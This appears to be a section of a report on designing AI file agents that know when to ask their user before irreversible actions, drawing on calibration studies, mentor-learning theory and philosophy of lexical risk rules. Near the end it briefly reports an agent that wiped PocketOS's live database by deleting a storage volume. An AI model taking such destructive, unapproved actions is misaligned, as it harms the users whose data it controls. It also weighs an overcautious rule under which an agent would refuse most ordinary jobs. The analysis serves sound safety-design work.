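*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Across all question sets, the models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. In one set, they guessed a person's age at death and estimated how likely the guess was to fall within a given number of years, which the researchers could check against official US life tables. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), agents reviewed 100 attempted software repairs by the same model and estimated the chance that each was correct. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*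 (Nel, 2025) used 300 questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events.

| What the model estimated | Average stated chance | How often it was true |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed age at death is within 1 year (11 models) | 34% | 10% |
| Guessed age at death is within 20 years (11 models) | 81% | 92% |
| Software repair is correct (GPT-5.2-Codex) | 73% | 35% |
| Software repair is correct (Gemini 3 Pro) | 77% | 22% |
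| Software repair is correct (Claude Opus 4.5) | 61% | 27% |
| Future event, rated below 10% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 5% | 19% |
| Future event, rated above 90% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 95% | 70% |

The models were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people, and it may explain why Dong and colleagues found models better calibrated on animals than on diagnoses.

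The two rows on future events are the closest to the extremes and the most worrying for a designer. Events that Claude Opus 4.5 rated very unlikely happened almost four times as often as it predicted. The sample is small (seven of 36 such events happened), so the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 35%. Elections and sports results are also harder to predict than the contents of a folder. But even the probabilities in this lowest band are about ten thousand times the threshold for client records, and these tests give no evidence that a model can tell five in a million from fifty in a million.

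Many models don't report probabilities that precisely. Michael and colleagues found that, on the lifespan questions, 91% of the figures from ordinary chat models and 61% of those from reasoning models were multiples of 5%. An agent that rounds this way can put the chance of destroying client records at 0, and never ask, or at 5%, which means an expected loss of $10,000. Small models can be worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

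Larger models do better on average. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and graded their stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and a random guesser who always reports 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five models did worse than the random guesser.

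A good Brier score is almost no evidence that a model estimates very small probabilities well, though. On average, a wrong probability worsens the score by the square of the error. If the true chance is five in a million and a model's estimate is one in a thousand, the estimate is 200 times too high, but the score gets worse by only about one millionth. A model could have the best score on such a test and still be useless for deciding whether to delete client records.

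Some of these errors can be corrected. Kaddour and colleagues reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01 by fitting a correction to its estimates using the actual results. This requires many past failures, which a designer has for software repairs but not for destroyed client records. They also told the reviewing agent to look for bugs instead of judging whether the repair was correct. The share of failed repairs that agents rated at least 70% likely to be correct fell from 72% to 45%, and the price of a review rose from 23 cents to 52 cents. Before each permanent deletion, the file agent could similarly have a second agent look for reasons to keep the folder. This would probably prevent some errors, but it wouldn't show whether the remaining risk was below five in a million.

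All the models in these tests have newer successors, which may be better calibrated, but proving that for errors this unlikely would still take hundreds of thousands of cases. A designer could ignore risks below some probability, but would still have to estimate each risk's probability to know which ones to ignore.

It is often easier to reduce the loss from an error (L) than to estimate its probability (p). If a holding folder limits the worst outcome to $30 of rework, about 90 trials without an error are enough to show that the agent's error rate is below the 3.3% threshold.

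### What irreversibility adds to the loss

The holding folder also lets the firm learn more before deciding whether to delete the files, a choice it would lose by deleting them now. This would be useful even if the designer knew every probability exactly.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this kind of decision in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Their example was developing a natural area, which nobody can reverse and whose benefits and drawbacks become clearer with time. They showed that even someone who doesn't mind risk should count the lost chance to use later information as a reason against developing now. They called the value of keeping that chance quasi-option value. Sunstein's advice to give something up to keep options open rests on this reasoning.

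Suppose the file agent could delete a folder of old project files. Deleting it now saves $50 in storage and clutter, but there is a 4% chance that somebody needs the files, in which case the loss is $1,000. If the agent waits a month, deletion will save only $25, but by then it will be clear whether anyone needs them. If somebody does, the agent keeps the files and saves nothing.

delete now: $50 − 0.04 × $1,000 = +$10

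wait a month: 0.96 × $25 + 0.04 × $0 = +$24

Deleting the files now is better than keeping them forever, so an agent that compared only those two options would delete them. But waiting is $14 better than deleting now.

The quasi-option value is the value of waiting with new information minus the value of waiting without it. If the agent learned nothing during the month, deleting the files at the end would be worth $25 − $40 = −$15, so it would keep them and gain $0. The information raises the value of waiting from $0 to $24, so the quasi-option value is $24, which is more than the $10 gain from deleting now.

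The option to wait also lowers the risk at which the agent should delete the files. The chance that somebody needs them has to be below about 2.6%, compared with 5% if the agent can't wait. At 4%, the agent should delete only if it will never learn more.

The value of waiting depends heavily on how much the agent will learn. If a month would reveal only half of the cases in which somebody needs the files, waiting is worth 0.98 × $25 − 0.02 × $1,000 = $4.50, and deleting now is better again. Waiting makes most sense when nobody can yet say whether the files are needed. If the user already knows, a $1 question is better than waiting or deleting without asking, because the agent can delete the files today in the 96% of cases where nobody needs them, for an average gain of $47.

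A designer can account for this without a new principle by having the agent include "wait and see" among its options when it compares expected losses. The designer shouldn't then add a premium for irreversibility to L, because that would count irreversibility twice. Waiting can also have irreversible effects, for instance if the folder contains personal data that leaks during the extra month.

Quasi-option value also helps little when the chance of disaster is tiny. New information can't be worth more than the expected loss it prevents, which is only 20 cents for a one-in-a-million chance of losing client records. If waiting costs the firm more than that, deleting now is the better choice by this calculation. Someone who finds that unacceptable needs a different objection, such as doubting the probability estimate or the value placed on the records.

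### Learning from a mentor without causing a catastrophe

An agent might avoid estimating small probabilities by learning which actions its user considers safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study when this is possible in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They count any irreparable harm as a catastrophe, including a serious medical error, so their results don't depend on where a designer sets a harm limit.

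In their model, the agent faces a series of T situations. In each one it can act or ask a mentor, who shows it what they would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never sees that number. Its aim is to make the product of these chances as large as possible:

chance of no catastrophe = (chance in round 1) × (chance in round 2) × … × (chance in round T)

An agent's chance of getting through a series of actions without a catastrophe is the product of its chances of avoiding one at each action, given that none has happened so far. If the risk is one in a million per action, the agent has only a 37% chance of getting through a million actions.

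Plaut and colleagues want the agent's total chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's as the number of rounds, T, grows, while the share of rounds in which it asks falls towards zero. This is much stricter than most theories of learning, which require only that the average loss per decision fall towards zero. An agent that made 1,000 fatal errors in a million decisions and 10,000 in 100 million would meet that weaker standard, since its error rate fell from 0.1% to 0.01%. The model assigns no penalty to asking a question, so it doesn't specify how much harm a question must prevent to justify the attention it takes.

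The agent needs a way to apply an answer to new cases. The researchers assume that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. The extra risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations, a measure of how different they are.

Even with this assumption, their first result is negative. If the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question falls towards zero, then in some cases the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

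The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent can't learn about one section from an answer about another. For example, a firm might have 10,000 clients, each with an unrelated rule about which files to keep. Suppose the agent makes a million decisions, spread evenly over the clients, and asks 1,000 questions. It learns the rules of at most 1,000 clients and has to guess for the other 9,000, so about 450,000 of its decisions are wrong. With the constant set to 1, each wrong decision in this construction has an average risk of one in 40,000 of causing catastrophe, so the agent has about a one in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe across all 450,000.

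The positive result applies when the mentor follows one fixed policy and the agent knows a set of candidate policies that includes it. The set can't be too flexible. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which every combination of yes and no answers matches some policy in the set. Policies of the form "delete everything older than some date" have a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off date deletes the newer of two files and keeps the older. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations aren't too concentrated in a few places. Otherwise, the set must meet a stricter condition, a finite Littlestone dimension, which the cut-off-date policies don't meet if dates can be arbitrarily close together.

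Under these conditions, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of rounds in which it asks falls towards zero, provided the situations it meets stay within a limited range. The algorithm does three things:

1. It gives each candidate policy a weight, reduces the weight of those that the mentor's answers contradict, and usually follows a policy picked at random according to the weights.
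2. It asks at random in a small share of rounds to keep improving the weights.
3. It asks whenever the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take.

The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes. The questions about unfamiliar situations limit how dangerous each mistake can be, because the agent acts alone only when the mentor has approved the same action in a similar case.

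### When actions change what happens next

In that model, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe, and its score compares its actions with what the mentor would do in the same situations. An agent that had already caused a catastrophe could still score well from then on by doing what the mentor would do in its place. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the work to an agent that also has to get useful things done, in a world that nobody can reset and where some actions permanently rule out others.

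The researchers illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions. One leads to "Heaven", with high rewards forever, and the other to "Hell", with low rewards forever. An agent that learns only by trying can't tell which is which until it is too late, but a mentor can show it the right one. The researchers compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that ends up in Hell scores badly even if it acts as well as possible from then on.

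Under conditions much like the earlier ones, they prove that the average gap between the agent's reward and the mentor's falls towards zero, and so does the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question. The proof relies on the agent never observing how dangerous its actions are. The agent's guarantee against catastrophe therefore has to hold for every definition of catastrophe that fits the assumptions. One such definition is ending up in situations the mentor would have avoided, so an agent with this guarantee stays close to the situations the mentor would reach and earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

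### An assistant with one busy user

The share of rounds with a question can fall very slowly. In the 2025 paper, it shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n + 2)), where n is the number of features needed to describe a situation, such as a file's age, size and owner. The table shows this as a percentage for a year of work at 100 decisions a day (25,000 decisions) and for a million decisions. The percentages leave out constant factors, so they show how the burden changes, not how many questions a real agent would ask.

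| Features (n) | 25,000 decisions | 1,000,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 3% |
| 3 | 28% | 18% |
| 10 | 63% | 53% |
| 100 | 95% | 93% |

With ten features, the user would answer 63 questions a day in the first year, and it would take 10²² decisions to bring the share the agent asks about down to 10%. The upper limit on the agent's extra risk of catastrophe shrinks no faster, so a designer can't use it to show that a file agent's risk is below five in a million. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, but suggest that starting with existing examples could greatly reduce the number of questions. A company with many users might collect such examples, but only where its users want the same things.

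Unlike most users, the mentor in these models is also always available, answers at once and never changes policy. The agent can at best approach the mentor's level of safety. If the clerk who supervises the file agent would delete the only copy of a client's records, an agent that learns perfectly from the clerk will delete it too.

The negative result means that no algorithm can guarantee both safety and few questions unless the user's wishes follow a pattern it can learn. A designer who promises both is relying on such a pattern and should check that it exists. The result concerns the worst case, and few firms have 10,000 clients with unrelated rules, so a real assistant may not have to keep asking forever.

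The third step of the algorithm is probably the most useful to a designer, since it determines when to ask without estimating the chance of disaster. The file agent could ask before permanently deleting any folder unlike those its user has already agreed to delete. If the user has approved deleting 40 folders of duplicate photographs, the agent could delete another such folder without asking, but it would ask about a folder of scanned contracts even if it was confident they were duplicates.

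This approach still requires a hard estimate, because the agent has to judge what is unfamiliar. The proofs assume that the agent measures similarity perfectly, which no current system can do. A folder labelled "photos" might contain photographs of signed contracts, and an agent that compared only folder names would treat them as familiar and delete them. But a designer can test whether the agent recognises unfamiliar content by using a few hundred deliberately misleading folders, without waiting for 600,000 deletions.

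## Always asking before a catastrophic error

An agent that asks only about unfamiliar folders still deletes familiar ones without asking, and each deletion carries a small chance of disaster. The lexicographic rule forbids the agent to take that chance to save its user a minute. Philosophers have stated the rule precisely and offered a practical defence of it, but an agent that applied it literally could hardly do any work.

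### The rule as two utility functions

In 2021, the philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches formalised the rule as a version of the precautionary principle, which calls for action against serious environmental threats before scientists are certain of them. Their model, as Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, describes it, has two utility functions. The first, u₁, is −1 for a catastrophic outcome and 0 for any other. The second, u₂, measures ordinary costs and benefits, such as lost minutes and money. EU₁ and EU₂ are the averages of these functions over an option's possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The agent should choose option B over option A if

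EU₁(B) > EU₁(A), or

EU₁(B) = EU₁(A) and EU₂(B) > EU₂(A)

Since u₁ is always −1 or 0, EU₁ is the negative of the probability of catastrophe. The table shows the rule applied to the folder of apparent duplicates, which has a one-in-a-million chance of holding the only copy of some client records. This assumes that the user would stop a wrong deletion if asked.

| Option | EU₁ | EU₂ |
|---|---|---|
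| Delete without asking | −0.000001 | $0 |
| Ask first | 0 | −$1 |

Asking has the higher EU₁, so the agent asks without comparing the dollars. It would ask even if the question took a week of the user's time.

The model keeps every axiom of expected utility theory except continuity, the assumption that any harm is worth risking if the odds are low enough. In *Continuity and catastrophic risk*, Stefánsson (2021) argues that someone who gives up continuity for catastrophes but keeps it for easy cases must also give up either transitivity or a weak principle about trade-offs.

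A designer can't get the same rule by simply keeping one utility function and making L infinite for catastrophes, because every chance of catastrophe would then be equally bad, however small. Smith (2025) shows this in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. Suppose a doctor can choose between three drugs that all cure a fatal disease. The chance of a fatal reaction is 20% with one, 1% with another and one in 10 million with the third. The doctor should use the third. But infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so all three drugs have the same infinite expected loss and the theory permits any of them.

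The file agent would have the same problem. If the clerk overlooks one wrong deletion in ten, asking lowers the chance of disaster from one in a million to one in ten million. But if L is infinite, both options are infinitely bad, so the agent has no reason to ask.

Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, defends lexical priorities against objections like these. Smith credits him with the idea of measuring value along several dimensions. In Smith's notation, a death counts as ⟨−1, 0⟩ and a headache as ⟨0, −1⟩, and the second number matters only when the first numbers are equal. The three drugs score −0.2, −0.01 and minus one ten-millionth on the first dimension, so the doctor must use the safest. With two dimensions, this is the same device as u₁ and u₂. It also avoids claiming that a death is infinitely worse than a headache. On Smith's reading, headaches don't count until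 someone has taken appropriate precautions against deaths.

### When the figures are too vague to calculate with

Bartha and DesRoches defend their model mainly as a faithful description of how people reason about precautions, but also on practical grounds. Sometimes nobody knows the probabilities and harms well enough to calculate an expected loss, or even to say whether continuity holds. In other cases, people might accept a trade-off at extreme odds but never at the odds they actually face. Suppose the firm's owner would accept a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing client records to save a minute, but the file agent's deletions always carry a risk of at least one in 10,000. The expected loss is then always at least $20, so the agent should always ask before deleting. The lexicographic rule gives the same answer without requiring a price for the records.

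Daniel Steel and Bartha make a similar case in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023). Stefánsson quotes their view that the model may be a "sufficiently good approximation" even if it isn't quite right in theory, and will probably produce better results than one that needs precise probabilities. They also answer the complaint that the precautionary principle gives no guidance when several catastrophes are possible. If the catastrophes are equally bad, the rule is to minimise their expected number. The file agent might have to choose between keeping old client records, which somebody could leak, and deleting them, which could destroy the only copy. If both outcomes would be equally catastrophic, it should choose the option less likely to cause a catastrophe.

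This rule appeals to designers because the agent only has to rank the chances of disaster. For example, the agent can know that moving a folder to a holding area is safer than deleting it permanently, even if it doesn't know whether the risk of deletion is five in a million or fifty. Models estimate the chances of unlikely events poorly, which gives this argument some support, because an agent that multiplied those estimates by $200,000 would often get the wrong answer.

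But ranking small risks isn't always easy. If leaving a full disk alone might stop tonight's backup, and clearing it might delete something important, the agent has to judge which of two tiny chances is smaller. It may be no better at comparing them than at estimating either one.

### What the literal rule would require

The bigger difficulty is that almost every action has some chance of ending in disaster. If the file agent sorts a report into a folder shared outside the firm, it could expose a client's bank details. Renaming a contract could break a link that another program needs to send a legal notice on time. These outcomes are very unlikely, but the rule applies whenever their probability is above zero.

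An agent that takes 100 actions a day would therefore ask about nearly all of them. If each question takes the user a minute, that adds up to more than 400 hours in a year of 25,000 actions.

The literal rule might not require the agent to ask. If the clerk could approve a wrong deletion by mistake, asking leaves some chance that the records will be lost. Leaving the folder alone is safer, unless the folder is itself a danger. Under that rule, the agent should therefore refuse this job and, for the same reason, most other jobs. "Always ask before a catastrophic error" is a milder instruction than "minimise the chance of catastrophe". A designer who wants an agent that asks and then gets on with the work has already accepted some risk for convenience.

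### How much risk to tolerate

Moral philosophers have faced this problem with absolute prohibitions. Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, whatever good it would do. But courts are never certain of guilt. Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) considers three ways to extend such a prohibition to uncertain cases and rejects them all.

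One option is to tolerate no risk. A court could then never convict anyone, just as the file agent could never delete anything without asking. Huemer points out that a rule against breaking promises, applied this way, would forbid practically every action, because any action might break a forgotten promise.

The opposite approach, applying the prohibition only when the bad result is certain, makes the rule useless because the file agent is never certain that a deletion will destroy client records.

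The remaining option is a probability limit. Above it, no benefit can justify the action, and below it, a large enough benefit can. This is how most people would probably repair the rule, and Huemer's objection is that small risks add up. Suppose the limit is one in 1,000, and the file agent deletes 400 unrelated folders, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster. Every deletion is well within the limit. But the chance of at least one disaster is

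1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 3.9%

which is 39 times the limit. The rule permits each deletion and forbids the whole set.

Huemer considers this a contradiction because of a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is appropriate to do A whether or not you do B, and appropriate to do B whether or not you do A, then it is appropriate to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases in which the actions interfere with each other, such as cutting two wires on a bomb that explodes only if both are cut. Deleting one folder doesn't make it more dangerous to delete an unrelated one, so the principle should apply.

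A ceiling on the total risk in a session would stop the agent after ten deletions, but Huemer thinks the problem recurs when limits apply to sequences of actions. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the permitted risk, they would exceed the limit over millions of trials. If each jury has to count the risks that other juries have taken, the standard of proof rises with every trial. If each juror counts only their own, someone who has already voted to convict despite a 4% doubt needs stronger evidence next time than a new juror does. Similarly, a user could divide the 400 folders among 40 agents, and each would delete its ten without asking.

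Limiting the risk to each person, instead of the total, has stranger results. In Huemer's example, a soldier may not impose more than a 10% risk of wrongful death on any individual. The soldier can end a war by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by letting a computer randomly pick which of ten cities, each with a million innocent inhabitants, to destroy with a nuclear missile. The limit forbids the shot but allows the missile, because nobody in the cities faces more than a 10% risk. Similarly, a limit of one in 1,000 per client would let the file agent run a faulty clean-up that was certain to destroy the records of one client in 2,000, picked at random, but would forbid a deletion with a one-in-900 chance of harming one particular client.

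Huemer's own solution is to give up lexical priority and give the harm a finite weight W, which can be as large as anyone likes. A chance p of causing the harm then has the weight p × W, which is the single-threshold rule. For the 400 folders, this rule is stricter than the probability limit. Each deletion has an expected loss of $20 and a question costs $1, so the agent asks every time.

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, argue that ordinary expected utility theory leaves room for the view that no number of minor benefits can outweigh a life. One way to get this result is to cap the total value of minor benefits. Suppose the first minutes an agent saves are worth about $1 each, but each further minute is worth a little less, so that the total never exceeds $100,000. Then no amount of saved time could justify the certain loss of $200,000 in client records,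 though saving a single minute could justify a one-in-a-million chance of it. The verdict still depends on how the designer groups decisions. If an agent faces a million deletions that each carry this risk, and asking about each would take a minute, no single deletion is worth a question. But together the deletions would destroy client records about once on average, and the time saved by not asking would be worth less than the records.

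### Harms that come in degrees

The lexicographic rule also needs a harm limit, and Stefánsson argues that there is no good way to set one when the harm comes in degrees. His example is a government deciding whether to impose a lockdown early in an epidemic. All the health experts agree that without a lockdown, at most x − 1 extra patients will need intensive care, one fewer than the number the government considers catastrophic. The government decides that the economic gain from staying open justifies this. Then an unreliable expert arrives and predicts x patients. Because there is some chance that this expert is right, the rule now says that no economic gain, however large, can justify staying open, even though the new prediction is only one patient higher.

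For the file agent, suppose each client's records are worth $2,000 and the firm counts the loss of 100 clients' records as catastrophic. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 99 clients' records has an expected loss of 19.8 cents, so the agent deletes the folder. If the folder holds one more client's records, the expected loss is 20 cents, and the agent has to ask even if asking takes a week.

The obvious response, making the limit vague so that no single client turns a tolerable loss into a catastrophe, can lead the designer back to a policy they already rejected. Suppose policy 0 for the agent risks the records of at most ten clients, and each later policy risks one more client's records and saves some more staff time. If one client never makes the difference, each policy is better than the one before, provided it saves enough time. But policy 190 risks 200 clients' records, which is clearly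 catastrophic, so the rule ranks policy 0 above it. The designer then has reason to go through the series again.

The designer could instead say that somewhere in the series it is indeterminate which of two neighbouring policies is better. If both are then permissible, the designer could still make circular choices, and if neither is, the designer is paralysed. Stefánsson calls the choice between extreme sensitivity, circular choices and paralysis a trilemma.

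Some catastrophes may avoid this problem because they don't come in degrees. Stefánsson grants, for the sake of argument, that human extinction differs in kind from near-extinction. On a much smaller scale, a firm either goes out of business or doesn't. But a natural boundary isn't always enough. If hospitals can treat only x − 1 patients, one more patient means that somebody goes without care. This is tragic, but Stefánsson doesn't think it can explain why some gain could justify risking x − 1 patients while no gain could justify risking x.

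Stefánsson also says the problem is theoretical, because it depends on very exact predictions and unusually convenient series of options. The lexical model may still do better than its rivals in many real decisions. Most designers would probably pick a cutoff, as legislators do with speed limits. But a driver slightly over the limit gets only a small fine, whereas under the lexicographic rule an arbitrary cutoff determines whether the user's time counts at all.

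### Ignoring very small risks

Lee-Stronach answers the problem of risk by leaving sufficiently unlikely outcomes out of the decision. These are called de minimis risks, a name Smith traces to a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) cites many philosophers who have used the same strategy to help absolutist theories give guidance under risk.

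In Smith's version, the agent lists the possible outcomes of each action and removes those whose probability is below the limit. It then rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1, and applies the lexicographic rule. Smith's example is a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache. If the drive has a one-in-10-million chance of killing somebody and the limit is one in 5 million, the driver may ignore the danger and go. Without a limit, the rule would forbid the drive no matter how many people had headaches.

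A designer who adopts the lexicographic rule to protect clients can make the agent less careful by setting the limit too high. With a limit of one in 1,000, the file agent would ignore a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying client records. It would accept an expected loss of $20 to avoid asking a $1 question, which the single-threshold rule forbids. For the agent to be at least as cautious as it would be under that rule, the limit can't be higher than five in a million. The designer then faces the earlier problem of establishing whether the risk of a deletion is below five in a million, which takes 600,000 deletions without an error.

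The limit also lets a tiny change in estimated risk reverse a decision, as Stefánsson shows with the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Before its first run in 2008, a few critics warned that it might create a black hole and end humanity. They were almost certainly wrong, but the chance that they were right was not zero, so the lexicographic rule without a limit would have cancelled the experiment. With a limit, the experiment could go ahead, but if one more professor's dissent pushed the estimated risk just above the limit, no benefit could justify it. A vague limit would again lead to circular choices or paralysis.

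Stefánsson finds this version of the trilemma less troubling than the one about degrees of harm, because anyone attracted to lexical priority should expect it. With any cut-off, a small change in probability can switch the decision. Under the single-threshold rule, the file agent switches from acting to asking if an odd file name raises its estimate from 4.9 to 5.1 in a million. But the expected loss rises only from 98 cents to $1.02, so a mistake near the threshold wastes a couple of cents. Under the lexicographic rule, the same change takes the risk from having no weight to outweighing everything else.

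A more basic problem is that an outcome's probability depends on how finely the agent divides the outcomes. Suppose a folder has a one-in-100,000 chance of holding the only copy of a client's records, with each of 50 clients equally likely to be the one affected, and the agent asks about any risk above five in a million. If it treats "some client loses their records" as one outcome, the risk is 10 in a million, so it asks. If it lists the clients separately, the risk for each is only 0.2 in a million, so it doesn't ask about any of them.

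Smith shows that dividing outcomes finely enough can leave the rule with nothing to calculate with. Suppose a pile of 10 million pills contains ten poisoned ones, and someone picks a pill at random for a friend with a headache. If each pill is a separate outcome, every outcome has a probability of one in 10 million. With the same one-in-5-million limit, the rule ignores them all, including the harmless ones. Lee-Stronach tries to prevent this by ignoring an outcome only if it is unlikely compared with the most likely outcome. At least one outcome then always remains, but dividing the outcomes differently can still change the decision.

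Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) conclude that such limits do not belong in a theory of how people should decide. They argue that a limit will either require people to ignore things they shouldn't, even somebody's certain death, or be unusable for people with ordinary information and computing power.

### Judging risk by abnormality

Smith's solution is to ignore abnormal outcomes instead of improbable ones. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. If a sober driver in a well-maintained car has a fatal accident on a short trip, people will look for a reason, such as a brake failure or a sudden illness. If someone takes a random pill from a pile that contains a poisoned one and dies, the death needs no further explanation.

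Smith ranks abnormality from 0, for perfectly normal outcomes, upwards. Probabilities of separate outcomes add up, but abnormality follows a different rule:

abnormality of "X or Y" = the lower of the abnormality of X and the abnormality of Y

Dividing an outcome into parts can't make all of it negligible, because at least one part is as normal as the whole. In the pill example, picking any one pill is as normal as picking any other, so the agent may never ignore the poison, even if only one pill in a billion is poisoned. Smith proves that once the outcomes are divided finely enough, dividing them further doesn't change the decision.

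For the file agent, this would distinguish between two deletions with the same one-in-a-million risk. In one, the agent has compared every file with a surviving copy and found them identical. The firm could lose the records only if something strange happened, such as a fault in the comparison software, so the agent may delete the folder. In the other, the agent picks one of a million archived folders at random to free some space, after being warned that one of them holds the only copy of a client's records. Nothing strange has to happen for it to pick that folder, so it should ask. The single-threshold rule treats the two deletions alike because each has an expected loss of 20 cents.

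This distinction is attractive to a designer because the agent can examine its evidence without estimating a tiny probability. Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson have raised three objections to the underlying theory, and Smith answers them in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*.

One objection is that if two options are identical except that one carries an extra abnormal risk, the theory treats them as equally good. The file agent would then have no reason to prefer an otherwise identical deletion method that also kept a backup. Smith replies that the agent could break such ties by ordinary expected utility, which would favour the backup. This works only for exact ties, so if the backup took even one second of the user's time, the theory would allow the agent to skip it.

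The next objection is that the theory lets people ignore abnormal dangers even when they are easy to deal with, such as treatable diseases. Smith answers that abnormality depends on the evidence. Someone planning a trip who has no symptoms and no known tick bite may ignore the possibility of early Lyme disease. If they then found a bite, having the disease would require less explanation, and they might have to take it into account.

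Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that the most extreme dangers can be the most abnormal, such as high levels of the radioactive gas radon in building materials. Smith replies that knowing the average level is low doesn't make a high level abnormal, though a clean test result would. He accepts that the theory sometimes ignores terrible outcomes, and thinks it should. One route to a grocery shop might have a slightly higher chance of a collision with a diplomat's car that eventually leads to nuclear war. A shopper who took this into account might choose the worse shop.

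Smith's answers to the last two objections are fairly convincing for single decisions, but his theory has more trouble with repeated ones. If a disaster would be equally abnormal in each of 400 deletions, then by the formula above, a disaster somewhere among the 400 is exactly as abnormal as a disaster in one. The theory therefore allows the agent to ignore it, although its probability is 3.9%. After 50,000 such deletions the probability is more than 99%, and the abnormality hasn't changed. The theory avoids Huemer's conflict between single actions and sequences because it allows the agent to ignore the risk in both.

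Smith acknowledges that an outcome can be both likely and abnormal, and calls the possibility troubling. He notes that a designer can set a stricter limit when the stakes are high, and that his theory permits people to ignore such risks but doesn't require them to. But he leaves a full answer for later work. According to *Three conceptions of risk*, which criticises the approach, even its supporters accept that abnormality can't provide everything people need from a notion of risk. Smith himself still uses probabilities to weigh the outcomes that aren't ignored.

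### Asking about kinds of action

So far, the agent has had to ask because of how likely a catastrophe is or how strange it would be. A must-ask list might instead require the file agent to ask before every permanent deletion, whatever the odds. The table compares such a list with a limit of five in a million on the chance of catastrophe.

| Action | Chance of losing client records | Probability limit | Must-ask list |
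|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently delete a folder with three checked copies | 1 in a billion | Act | Ask |
| Permanently delete a folder of apparent duplicates | 1 in 100,000 | Ask | Ask |
| Move client records to a folder that a nightly script may empty | 1 in 1,000 | Ask | Act |

The list prompts an unnecessary question in the first case and misses a serious danger in the third, but it avoids most of the objections to the lexicographic rule. Huemer notes that a rule that tolerates no risk might be reasonable if it concerned only features that many actions have no chance of having. Renaming a file might lead to disaster, but it isn't a permanent deletion, so the agent can do it without asking. The rule is still useful because the agent can know with near certainty when it is issuing a permanent delete command.

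The agent asks about each of the 400 deletions, so even many small risks can't go ahead without the user's approval. Dividing the deletions among 40 agents doesn't reduce the number of questions. It also doesn't matter how anyone divides up the outcomes. The agent can ask without anyone having to call the loss of client records infinitely bad or claim that no amount of saved time could justify the risk. Once the user agrees, the deletion goes ahead with whatever risk is left.

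Some lists contain arbitrary numbers. If the agent must ask before deleting more than 50 files, it deletes 50 without asking but asks about 51. This resembles Stefánsson's cut-off between x − 1 and x patients, but much less depends on it. The 51st file leads to one $1 question, and doesn't forbid the deletion or make the user's time worthless.

Harmless actions can also combine into a harmful one. The agent might copy a bank statement into a project folder, and an hour later share the folder with a supplier. If the list of actions that require asking includes only sending documents outside the firm, the agent may not recognize either step as one of them. The designer can add "changing who can open a folder" to the list, but only if they think of that risk beforehand.

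The more serious weakness is that the agent may not recognise what kind of action it is taking. Huemer discusses the same weakness in the doctrine of double effect, which in its absolute form forbids intentionally harming innocent people but can allow harming them as a side effect. A bomber pilot can know that he isn't aiming at civilians even if he doesn't know whether any will die. But he may not know whether the people he is aiming at are innocent. He then has to decide how likely their innocence must be before he must hold his fire, and the same three unsatisfactory answers apply.

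The wording of the list determines how often this happens. If the entry is "deleting client records", the agent has to judge what a folder contains. It might think there is a 0.1% chance that a folder of old scans includes a client's file. If it asks whenever there is any chance, it will ask about every folder. If it asks only when certain, it will miss most of the dangerous ones. If it asks above some probability, the designer has to choose that threshold, and the small risks below it add up. The entry "running a permanent delete command" avoids this problem because ordinary software can detect the command without relying on the agent's judgement.

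A list of actions the agent must ask about will miss other ways to do the same damage if its entries name specific commands. An agent can also destroy a file by saving another one over it, or by running a script that contains a deletion. The agent that wiped out PocketOS's live database deleted a storage volume. A list that mentioned only databases would have protected the firm only if the agent had realised that the volume contained one.

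If the agent misclassifies some actions, small risks add up again, but usually to a smaller total. Suppose the agent fails to recognise 1% of permanent deletions, each deletion has a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, and the user stops every wrong deletion that the agent asks about. The risk per deletion falls to one in a million, and the risk over 400 deletions falls from 3.9% to 0.04%. A designer can also check the 1% figure. By the rule of three, about 300 test deletions with no misses are enough to show that the miss rate is below 1%, whereas measuring the risk of disaster directly would take hundreds of thousands.

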